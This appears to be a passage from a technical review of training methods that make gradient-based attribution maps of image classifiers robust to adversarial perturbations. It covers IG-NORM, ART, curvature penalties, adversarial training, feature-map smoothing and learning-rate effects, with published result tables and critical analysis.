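IG-NORM measures the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. IG-SUM-NORM moves that loss to the altered image by setting $\lambda=1$ and $s(\cdot)=\mathrm{sum}(\cdot)+\beta\|\cdot\|_1$:

$$\max_{x'\in N(x,\epsilon)}\Big\{\ell(x',y)+\beta\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}.$$

This is adversarial training with an extra attribution term, and $\beta=0$ gives back plain adversarial training.

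IG-NORM also protects predictions to some extent. A sum is never larger than the corresponding $\ell_1$ norm, so with $\lambda=1$ the IG-NORM objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and lowering it limits that loss. On Flower, a dataset of flower photographs in 17 classes, Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which removes this guarantee. The IG-NORM network classified 24% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for adversarial training and 47% for IG-SUM-NORM.

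For a one-layer network, adversarial training and IG-NORM with $\lambda=1$ coincide. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ and the loss be $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, with $g$ convex and never decreasing, as in logistic regression. The gradient always points along $w$ or directly against it, so pixel $i$ receives the fraction $w_i\delta_i/(w\cdot\delta)$ of the change in the loss. The worst perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\delta_i=-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Every pixel then pushes the loss up, no attribution is negative, and the sum equals the $\ell_1$ norm. Both objectives reduce to

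$$g\big(-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

Chen and colleagues identify this as soft-margin training, which requires inputs to be on the correct side of the decision boundary and some distance from it. With $w=(3,4)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the extra term is 0.7. For an input with $y\,w\cdot x=1$, this reduces the effective margin to 0.3 and raises the logistic loss from 0.31 in ordinary training to 0.55.

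They conclude from this that robust interpretation and robust prediction coincide for such models. This is true of their penalty but not of attribution robustness in general, since a linear classifier's input gradient is constant even when its predictions are unstable.

They also define a version in which the attacker shifts the whole data distribution within an average budget. If a penalty on distance replaces the fixed budget, this version also reduces to a separate maximisation at each input, so they used only the simpler objective in their experiments.

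### Two loops and second derivatives

Training has the same structure as adversarial training. An inner loop searches for the altered image with the largest penalty, and an outer step updates the network's parameters on that image.

Because the penalty is computed from gradients, both steps need second derivatives. On MNIST, the inner loop took 40 steps and approximated each IG path with 10 points, so the program had to compute 400 gradients for every training image and differentiate them all again. Adversarial training with the same number of steps needs 40 gradients and no second derivatives. The outer step could use 50 points because it runs only once per update. For the larger colour images, Chen and colleagues reduced the inner loop to 7 steps with 5 points each.

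The optimisation did not work very well. When training on MNIST stopped, the ordinary loss was about 1 but the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Training became unstable as networks got deeper, and Chen and colleagues thought the second derivatives might be the cause. Training also failed to converge if they weighted the penalty too heavily, but the attributions were not much steadier when the weight was too low.

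Chen and colleagues' test of the number of points in the outer step also raises a doubt about the gains on MNIST. With 50 points, IG-NORM kept 71% of the top 100 pixels under attack, with a Kendall's tau of 0.28. With 100 points, which should approximate the integral better, it kept only 60%, with a tau of 0.22, compared with 63% and 0.24 for adversarial training. They used 50 points because that setting gave the best attribution robustness, so part of IG-NORM's advantage on this dataset may be due to chance. Several training runs at each setting would show how much the results vary by chance.

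### Making the gradient resemble the image

Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients that look like the image. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, made this resemblance the goal of training and called the method ART. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's logit. Adding and subtracting the image and applying the triangle inequality gives

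$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\epsilon .$$

If the gradient equalled the image everywhere within the perturbation budget, it could change no more than the image does. Such resemblance is therefore enough for stability, but it isn't necessary, because the gradient of a linear classifier's score is constant whether or not it resembles the image.

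Since gradients and images have different scales, Singh and colleagues compare only their directions. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart, which is at most 2. For unit vectors, the bound is therefore informative only if the gradient and the image have a cosine similarity above about 0.5 for every perturbation within the budget.

The training term is a triplet loss, which pulls one item towards an anchor and pushes another away from it. The anchor here is the image:

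$$L_{\mathrm{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big[\cos(g^{i^*}(x),x)-\cos(g^{y}(x),x)\big]\Big),$$

where $g^y$ is the gradient for the correct class and $g^{i^*}$ the gradient for the wrong class with the highest score. The loss falls as the correct class's gradient becomes more like the image and the wrong class's becomes less like it.

ART's loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. Similarities of 0.1 for the correct class and $-0.6$ for the wrong one give a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.5, even though the bound on the correct class's gradient is much worse at 0.1 than at 0.6. ART therefore doesn't strictly minimise the bound that motivates it.

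For each training image, ART takes three steps to search for the nearby image with the highest $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$. It then lowers the classification loss plus half of $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$ at that image. The gradients in $L_{\mathrm{attr}}$ use softplus with $\beta=50$ instead of ReLU, because the second derivatives would otherwise vanish.

*FAR* (2020) proposes a general framework for attributional robustness. Its objective adds to the loss the worst-case distance between a quantity measured at the perturbed input and a target. This objective reduces to ART only when the target is zero. ART's term doesn't use the map at the original image, so it never compares two maps. It makes maps stable only indirectly, by making each one resemble its own image.

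Singh and colleagues compared several training terms on CIFAR-10 by attacking the IG maps of the resulting networks:

- Penalising the Euclidean change in the gradient preserved 75% of the top 100 pixels.
- Penalising the Euclidean distance between gradient and image preserved 68%.
- Penalising the cosine distance between gradient and image preserved 91%.
- The full triplet loss preserved 93%.

Resemblance to the image did not help when they measured it by Euclidean distance. Most of the improvement came when they switched to a measure that ignores scale, so penalising the angle between two gradients might have worked about as well. They did not test this, but Joo and colleagues, discussed below, later based a method on it.

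### Concentrating the map

An attribution map that resembles the image can also highlight the wrong region. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) points out that if an object is darker than its background, such a map will favour the background. Bright pixels elsewhere in the image cause the same problem.

They ask instead that the correct class have a concentrated map and the most likely wrong class a spread-out one. Their contrastive regulariser computes an IG map for each of these classes at an altered image. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, giving distributions $P_{\mathrm{true}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{wrong}}$ over the pixels. The loss compares both with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every pixel the same score:

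$$L_{\mathrm{contrast}}=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{wrong}})-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{true}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. For a four-pixel image, the map $(0.7,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ has a divergence of 0.43 from uniform. If this is the correct class's map and the wrong class's map is uniform, the loss is $-0.43$. Swapping the maps gives a loss of $+0.43$.

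Sarkar and colleagues justify this by observing that an object usually covers a small part of a picture. The assumption suits images of a traffic sign better than images of a disease that affects both lungs. The term for the correct class also has no lower limit, because a softmax becomes more concentrated as its inputs grow. Training can therefore lower the loss by scaling up the scores without changing their proportions.

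Their other regulariser penalises changes in attribution, weighting each pixel's change separately. Let $A_i$ be pixel $i$'s original score for the correct class and $\Delta A_i$ the change in that score. The penalty is $|\Delta A_i|$ if the change has the opposite sign to the score, and $|A_i\,\Delta A_i|$ if it has the same sign and so reinforces the score.

For a pixel with a score of 0.5, a fall of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the penalty and a rise of 0.1 adds 0.05. The weighting is meant to protect important pixels, but it barely penalises increases in unimportant ones, even though Sarkar and colleagues list large changes in low-scored pixels as a cause of poor attribution robustness. For example, a pixel with a score of 0.01 can rise by 0.6, overtaking the pixel that scored 0.5, and add only 0.006 to the penalty.

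They also assume that the attribution along the path from $x$ to $x'$ equals the difference between the two IG maps with a black baseline. The example of $x_1x_2$ shows that the totals are equal but the values for individual pixels need not be.

The search for the altered image maximises the loss plus the $\ell_1$ norm of its attributions, much as in IG-SUM-NORM. Sarkar and colleagues left the contrastive term out of this search because it needs another IG calculation at every step. Training took at most 20 to 25% longer than with Chen and colleagues' method. On MNIST, the contrastive term alone preserved 77% of the top 100 pixels, the weighted term alone 78%, and both together 81%, compared with 72% for IG-SUM-NORM.

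### Penalising curvature or the angle between gradients

The methods described so far require a search at every training step for an input perturbation that changes the attribution. Penalising the model's curvature with respect to its input, measured by the Hessian, can avoid this search.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) used this idea. It added an approximate norm of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss to the training objective, according to *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2022). Cross-entropy is itself curved, so the penalty doesn't vanish for ReLU networks, but it can still miss the jumps in the gradient where ReLUs switch on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues' follow-up paper instead penalised the Hessian of the class score in networks with softplus activations.

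An exact Hessian $H$ is too large to compute at every step. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has $3{,}072^2$ entries, or about 9.4 million. A standard method estimates $\|H\|_F^2$ with $\|Hv\|_2^2$, where $v$ is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. This estimate is correct on average, and computing $Hv$ takes one extra backward pass.

Joo and colleagues argue that a small Hessian norm does not guarantee a stable explanation. Suppose the gradient is $(3,4)$ at one input and $(4,3)$ at a neighbouring one. The two gradients are 1.41 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 10 divides every logit by 10. The distance between the gradients falls to 0.14, and the Hessian also shrinks by a factor of 10. But the predicted class and the cosine similarity are unchanged, and the heat map looks the same once normalised for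 display. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the explanation more stable.

Their proposed measure ignores this scaling:

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla S(x+\delta),\,\nabla S(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $S$ is the logit of the correct class. For a small step of length $\epsilon$, they prove that

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta)\le\frac{\epsilon\,\|\nabla^2S(x)\|_F+O(\epsilon^2)}{\|\nabla S(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

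The bound depends on the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient, so shrinking both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The geometric bound of Dombrowski and colleagues depends on the same relative size.

The classification loss limits this loophole, because very small logits make every prediction uncertain and so raise the cross-entropy. Joo and colleagues still show it occurring in a two-layer network trained on artificial data. An extra term in the training loss gave this network a small Hessian and small gradients, but the gradients at two neighbouring points had a very low cosine similarity.

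Their training objective adds both measures to the classification loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta)+\lambda_{\ell_2}\big\|\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\big\|_2\Big].$$

They keep the $\ell_2$ term because the cosine term alone does not limit how much the gradient's length varies, which they thought could make training unstable. The perturbation $\delta$ is uniform random noise drawn once per training step, with no inner search. Treating $\nabla S(x)$ as a constant during the update made training about 25% faster, with no significant loss of accuracy or stability.

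The lower computational requirements allowed a test on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. The test measured the average cosine similarity between an image's gradient maps before and after random noise of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale was added. With a ResNet-18, the similarity was 0.79 after ordinary training, 0.83 with the Hessian penalty, 0.91 with the $\ell_2$ term alone and 0.94 with both terms. Accuracy was 79% with ordinary training and 78% with both terms.

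The $\ell_2$ term alone provided about four fifths of the improvement. Its value shrinks with the logits exactly as the Hessian does, so scaling explains little of the Hessian penalty's poorer result. A more likely explanation is that the Hessian describes the curvature only at the training input, while the $\ell_2$ term compares gradients across the whole range of the noise. The test also favoured methods that train on random noise, since it used the same kind of noise.

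### Results from 2019 and 2020

The table gives published results for IG maps under the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. The budget is an $\ell_\infty$ limit, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. "Accuracy, attacked" is accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions.

| Dataset and network | Budget; k; steps | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | Top-k overlap | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
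| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 0.1; 100; 100 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 0.1; 100; 100 | Adversarial | 85.7% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 0.1; 100; 100 | IG-NORM | 85.1% | 66.0% | 59.2% | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 0.1; 100; 100 | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.4% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 0.1; 100; 100 | Sarkar and colleagues | 85.5% | 71.6% | 81.5% | 0.72 |
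| Flower, small ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.50 |
| Flower, small ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 0.78 |
| Flower, small ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% | 0.76 |
| Flower, small ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% | 0.80 |
| Flower, small ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Sarkar and colleagues | 83.1% | 51.5% | 69.5% | 0.81 |
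| Flower, wide ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 38.2% | 0.56 |
| Flower, wide ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Adversarial | 92.6% | 69.9% | 80.8% | 0.84 |
| Flower, wide ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | ART | 93.2% | 33.1% | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| Flower, wide ResNet | 8/255; 1,000; 100 | Sarkar and colleagues | 90.3% | 74.3% | 95.5% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 8/255; 100; 50 | Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 40.3% | 0.49 |
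| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 8/255; 100; 50 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 44.1% | 69.0% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 8/255; 100; 50 | ART | 89.8% | 37.6% | 92.9% | 0.92 |

Rows are comparable only if they share a dataset and a network. On Flower, plain adversarial training preserved 56% of the top pixels with the small ResNet and 81% with the wide one. This gap is larger than any gap between adversarial training and a regulariser on the same network. Singh and colleagues printed ART's results for the wide network beside IG-NORM results they had copied from the small one. On the wide network, ART did no better than adversarial training on Flower but much better on CIFAR-10.

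The comparison between Sarkar and colleagues' method and IG-SUM-NORM also needs some caution. Sarkar and colleagues describe the overlaps and correlations in their tables as medians, but their figures for the earlier methods are identical to those that Chen and colleagues call averages. If Sarkar and colleagues' own results are medians, part of the difference may come from comparing medians with averages. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so the accuracies of 82.4% and 83.1% differ by a single image.

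Regularised networks usually had more stable attribution maps than adversarially trained ones. On Flower, the attack left the ordinary network's maps sharing only 8% of their top 1,000 pixels with the original maps, little more than the roughly 6% that two unrelated maps of a 128 by 128 image would share by chance.

More stable attribution maps don't necessarily come with more robust predictions. On CIFAR-10, ART preserved far more of the top pixels than adversarial training but was less accurate on attacked images. When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to ART's inner search, accuracy on attacked images rose from 38% to 52%, but top-pixel overlap fell from 93% to 74%, still slightly higher than with adversarial training. Work on combining explanations with adversarial training continued with *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training*, which appeared in March 2026.

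These are historical results for small image datasets and convolutional networks. They don't show how well the same penalties would work on transformers.

### Other attacks and other attribution methods

A network trained to resist one attack may still fail against others. The results in the table partly address this concern, because the test attack lowers the scores of the top pixels, which none of the training searches did. But training and testing both used gradient steps and small $\ell_\infty$ changes, and all the results are for IG maps.

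Chen and colleagues repeated their tests using the input gradient instead of IG in both the attack and the attribution maps. IG-SUM-NORM still did better than adversarial training on three of the four datasets. On Flower, it preserved 66% of the top pixels, compared with 54% for adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training did better, with 58% to IG-SUM-NORM's 55%. With IG, the same networks had scored 46% and 72% respectively, so a large gain with one attribution method can disappear with another.

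ART also outperformed the ordinary network with other attribution methods, but its scores were lower. On CIFAR-10, its overlap for the input gradient was 76%, compared with 14% for the ordinary network. For GradSHAP, which averages gradients over randomly chosen baselines, the figures were 48% and 5%. GradSHAP's random sampling may partly explain the lower overlap.

Singh and colleagues also tested the networks with the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, which pushes an image's attribution map towards that of another image. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ART network preserved 71% of the top pixels, with a tau of 0.65, compared with 32% and 0.36 for the adversarially trained network. ART's 71% is much lower than the 93% in the table, so testing with a single attack can overstate how stable a network's maps are.

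Attribution maps can also be tested without an attack, by checking whether they locate the object. On photographs of birds, Singh and colleagues fitted a box around the high-scoring region of each map and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with a box drawn by a person. With input-gradient maps from a ResNet-50, the box was correct for 83% of images after ART, 67% after adversarial training and 50% after ordinary training. With class activation maps, which use the activations of a late layer, it was correct for 59% after ART and 60% after ordinary training. The improvement was therefore specific to the kind of map that ART trains. Since ART trains the gradient to resemble the image, a gradient map that outlines the bird doesn't show that the network relied on the bird.

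Joo and colleagues trained with random noise and tested with a deliberate attack that moved the attribution towards a frame around the edge of the image. To score the attacked image's map, they started with a blank image, restored the original image's pixels in the order of the map's scores, and averaged the network's probability for the correct class along the way. A higher average means the map still ranks useful pixels first. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, gradient maps averaged 32% after ordinary training, 38% with the Hessian penalty and 49% with their two terms.

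On ImageNet-100, the average score for attribution maps of attacked images rose from 30% with ordinary training to 37% with regularised training. Most of this gain came from better maps overall, since the average for unattacked images also rose, from 40% to 45%. Regularisation gave modest protection against the attack, which lowered the ordinary network's average by 10.0 points and the regularised network's by 8.2.

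All of these attacks on the maps follow gradients, so they can fail because a network's gradients are misleading, even if its attributions are unstable. Singh and colleagues checked for this problem, known as gradient masking, by attacking ART's predictions in other ways. Increasing the attack from 40 to 500 steps lowered accuracy only from 37.6% to 37.2%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than the gradient-based one, leaving accuracy at 44.7%. Together, these results are good evidence against gradient masking in the predictions. However, an attack on the maps needs second derivatives, which could be misleading even if the gradients are reliable, so the maps need a separate gradient-free test.

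## How adversarial training and other training choices affect attribution stability

Adversarial training made attribution maps more stable in most of the comparisons above, even though its loss has no attribution term. Other training choices, such as the learning rate, may have a similar side effect with less computation.

### Small datasets and large ones

Kamath and colleagues found that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions than ordinary models on smaller datasets, but not on larger ones.

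The choice of measure limits how large the advantage of adversarial training can appear. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary networks score about 40% under the strict measure and above 90% with the one-pixel tolerance, so a better training method can gain fewer than 10 points instead of 60. Kamath and colleagues report that on these two datasets and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, the top-k attack caused changes that exceeded the one-pixel tolerance in fewer than a fifth of the images. Much of adversarial training's gain on small images under the strict measure may therefore be protection against very short shifts.

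A "larger" dataset can have bigger images, more classes or more examples, and each may affect attribution stability differently. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that adversarial training cut the sensitivity of a ResNet-50's input gradient by about two thirds on ImageNette, which has full-size photographs from only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes. So image size alone probably doesn't remove adversarial training's advantage, although they measured the angle between attribution maps rather than top-k overlap.

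### Sparser maps and less accurate networks

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. They used a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for ImageNette. For each dataset, they explained the network's predictions on 1,000 random test images that all three versions classified correctly, so differences in accuracy could not directly affect the comparison.

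They measured sparsity, the concentration of the scores in a few features, with the Gini index. If $|A|_{(1)}\le\dots\le|A|_{(d)}$ are the absolute scores in increasing order, then

$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|A|_{(k)}}{\|A\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}.$$

The index is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has the entire score. The four-pixel map $(0.7,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ has an index of 0.45. A large map of Gaussian noise would have an index of about 0.41, so the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's gradient maps, at 0.49, are only slightly more concentrated than noise.

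The table also gives relative output stability (ROS), where lower values mean a more stable map.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, attacked | Gini, gradient | ROS, gradient | Gini, IG | ROS, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.77 | 7.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.83 | 9.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.82 | 8.56 |
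| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.61 | 4.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.71 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.63 | 5.56 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.66 | 5.60 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 5.57 |

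Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two small-image datasets and by 25.5 points on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 9.1% to 19.5%. The stability tests covered only images that every version of the network classified correctly, so they leave out the extra errors that users would have to accept for any improvement in the attribution maps.

How much adversarial training lowers accuracy depends heavily on how it is done. Bhusal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, about three times the 8/255 used in the earlier results, where adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 points. Their 54.3% accuracy under attack would be remarkable at a budget of 0.1, since Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 44% at 8/255. Bhusal and colleagues don't give the budget of their test attack, which was probably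 smaller or weaker than the one in training.

On ImageNette, the training budget was only 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary image file. Training with this budget lowered accuracy by 25.5 points, yet the network still failed on nearly 88% of attacked images. This suggests that training went badly or that the test attack was much stronger than the training one. Either way, we can learn little from the ImageNette rows about networks that do resist attack.

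Bhusal and colleagues tested stability under random noise. They added Gaussian noise to each image, kept the copies that the network still put in the same class, and compared attribution maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical pictures. As the noise grew, similarity fell fastest for the ordinary networks and slowest for the smoothed ones. However, sparse maps have an advantage on this measure because two nearly blank patches score as nearly identical.

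### How ROS can worsen while the map steadies

Adversarial training raised ROS for every map, which means the maps became less stable. The increase ranged from 0.7% for IG on ImageNette to 27% for IG on Fashion-MNIST, and was 9% for the input gradient on CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network's explanations can change even when its logits barely change.

Their definition of ROS allows another explanation, which they don't test. ROS can rise simply because training has steadied the logits. Suppose an ordinary network's map changes by 10% while its logits move by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. After adversarial training, the map changes by only 6%, but the logits move by only 0.2, so the ratio rises to 0.3, a worse ROS even though the map is steadier.

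Sparsity can have the same effect. The paper still divides by each feature's own score, so unimportant features with scores near zero can dominate the measure, and a sparse map has more of them.

These are inferences from the formula, and the figures only partly support the second. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's Gini index rose by 0.19 and its ROS by 9%, but on Fashion-MNIST, IG's index rose by only 0.06 and its ROS by 27%. The smoothing step also lowered ROS on Fashion-MNIST but barely changed sparsity. Separate figures for the change in the map and the change in the logits would settle the question.

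Computing the Fashion-MNIST figures for IG also involves dividing by zero scores, because the image backgrounds and the baseline are both black. The paper doesn't describe how its code handles these zeros.

### Blurring the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to repair ROS by smoothing inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $F$, each a grid of activations showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Their block computes

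$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(F)=F+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(F)\big).$$

The Gaussian filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$ replaces each activation with a weighted average over a 3 by 3 window, separately in each map. A learned $1\times1$ convolution then mixes the blurred maps at each position, and the block adds the result to the original. This is meant to suppress sharp local jumps in the activations before they reach the input gradient. The block stays in the network during adversarial training, so the training attack also works through it. It also stays in place for prediction, so an attribution explains the network that made the prediction, unlike with β-smoothing.

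The formula doesn't guarantee smoothing, because the learned weights can be negative, and subtracting a blurred map from the original is a standard way to sharpen an image. The example feature maps in the paper look smoother, though, so the trained block seems to work as intended in those cases.

The improvements in ROS are mostly small. For the gradient on CIFAR-10, adding the block after the first group of layers lowered the adversarially trained network's ROS from 2.55 to 2.54, still above the ordinary network's 2.33. With the block after the second or third group, ROS was 0.23 or 0.24 above the ordinary network's, slightly worse than the 0.22 for adversarial training without the block.

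Two tables in the paper also give different ROS values for IG with smoothing: 4.36 and 4.16 on CIFAR-10, and 5.57 and 5.59 on ImageNette. The CIFAR-10 discrepancy matters because the ordinary network's ROS is 4.25, so the smoothed network is less stable by the first value and more stable by the second.

A comparison of two filters suggests how much ROS may vary by chance. Besides the Gaussian filter, Bhusal and colleagues tried a mean filter, which weights all nine positions equally. They set the Gaussian's standard deviation from the image width, and for CIFAR-10 it is about 5 positions in a window only 3 positions wide. On all three datasets, the corners of the window get at least 95% of the centre's weight, so the Gaussian filter is almost a mean filter. Yet on ImageNette the gradient's ROS was 2.77 with one filter and 2.52 with the other, a larger gap than the 0.14 between ordinary and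 adversarial training. For IG on Fashion-MNIST, the two filters gave 8.56 and 10.18. If such similar filters produce such different results, many of the smaller gaps in the main table could come from the randomness of training. The paper reports no spread across training runs that would rule this out.

### Removing pixels and asking students

To check whether the maps highlight pixels that affect the network's output, Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, which removes the highest-scored pixels step by step. It fills each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, so that the altered image still resembles a natural one. They measured the average drop in the network's output, and a larger drop means that the highlighted pixels were more influential.

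For IG on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.42 with ordinary training to 0.49 with adversarial training, and was still 0.49 with smoothing. For the gradient on ImageNette, it was 0.13 with either kind of training and 0.19 with smoothing. But for IG on Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.31 with adversarial training and 0.28 with smoothing. These scores also depend on how strongly each network reacts to missing pixels, so a higher score for a different network doesn't necessarily mean a better attribution map.

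They also asked 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, to rate gradient maps for ten Fashion-MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. The students saw the maps from the three networks in random order, without knowing which network produced each one. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification.

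| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in ratings. Smoothing added 0.34 points for information but only 0.06 for trust. The paper reports a p-value below $10^{-10}$ even for the 0.06-point difference, which is hard to believe unless the students nearly always gave the two maps the same score. In their comments, students often called the adversarial maps sharper but incomplete, and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. The ratings measure how convincing a map looks, since the students had no way to check it against the network's computation.

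### Larger learning rates

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and changing it adds no computation per step. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate makes gradient attributions more robust.

Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss as a function of a single network parameter is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the parameter's distance from the bottom. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies this distance by $1-\eta\lambda$, which brings the parameter closer only if the curvature $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. A rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200, while a rate of 0.1 allows only 20. Training with a large rate therefore bounces out of sharp valleys and can settle only in flatter ones. Researchers call the largest rate at which training remains stable the edge of stability.

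Attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input, so the argument needs a link between the two. In a linear layer $z=w\cdot x$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $x$ and the gradient with respect to the input is $w$, so the size of one limits the size of the other once the lengths of $w$ and $x$ are known. For a deep network, Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results into

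$$\mathbb E\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big]\le\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\big]\le\frac{2}{c\,\eta},\qquad c=\sum_{l}\frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_xh_{l-1}\|^2}.$$

$G_x$ and $G_\theta$ approximate the Hessians of the loss with respect to the input and the parameters, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Layer $l$ has weights $\theta_l$ and takes the activations $h_{l-1}$ as input. For a single linear layer, $c$ is $\|x\|^2/\|w\|^2$.

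Their Proposition 1 states that, on average, the larger of two learning rates leads to a network whose largest input curvature is lower or about the same. It makes these assumptions:

- Stochastic gradient descent runs at a constant rate and has nearly converged to a stable solution.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in both the parameters and the input.
- The quantity $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

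The paper supports the third assumption with a measurement on a small three-layer MNIST network. It claims that the second assumption holds in practice when the attribution explains a class's log-probability instead of its logit. But the log-probabilities of a ReLU network have the same kinks as its logits, so the theory leaves out the jumps in the gradient. The paper also excludes early training and adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each parameter and are the usual choice for transformers.

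Even with all three assumptions, the proof shows only that an upper bound on the curvature falls. With $c=1$, for example, the bound could fall from 20 to 10 while the curvature itself rises from 4 to 8. The proof relies on the gap between the bound and the curvature shrinking as the rate rises, but a shrinking gap works against the conclusion. In this example, the gap shrinks from 16 to 2 while the curvature doubles.

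The case for larger learning rates therefore depends on the experiments, which used 500 ImageNette images for each network and searched for the perturbation that changed the normalised gradient map most. The sensitivity in the table is the distance between two maps of length 1, so it ranges from 0 to 2, apart from a very small penalty for changing the output.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
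|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

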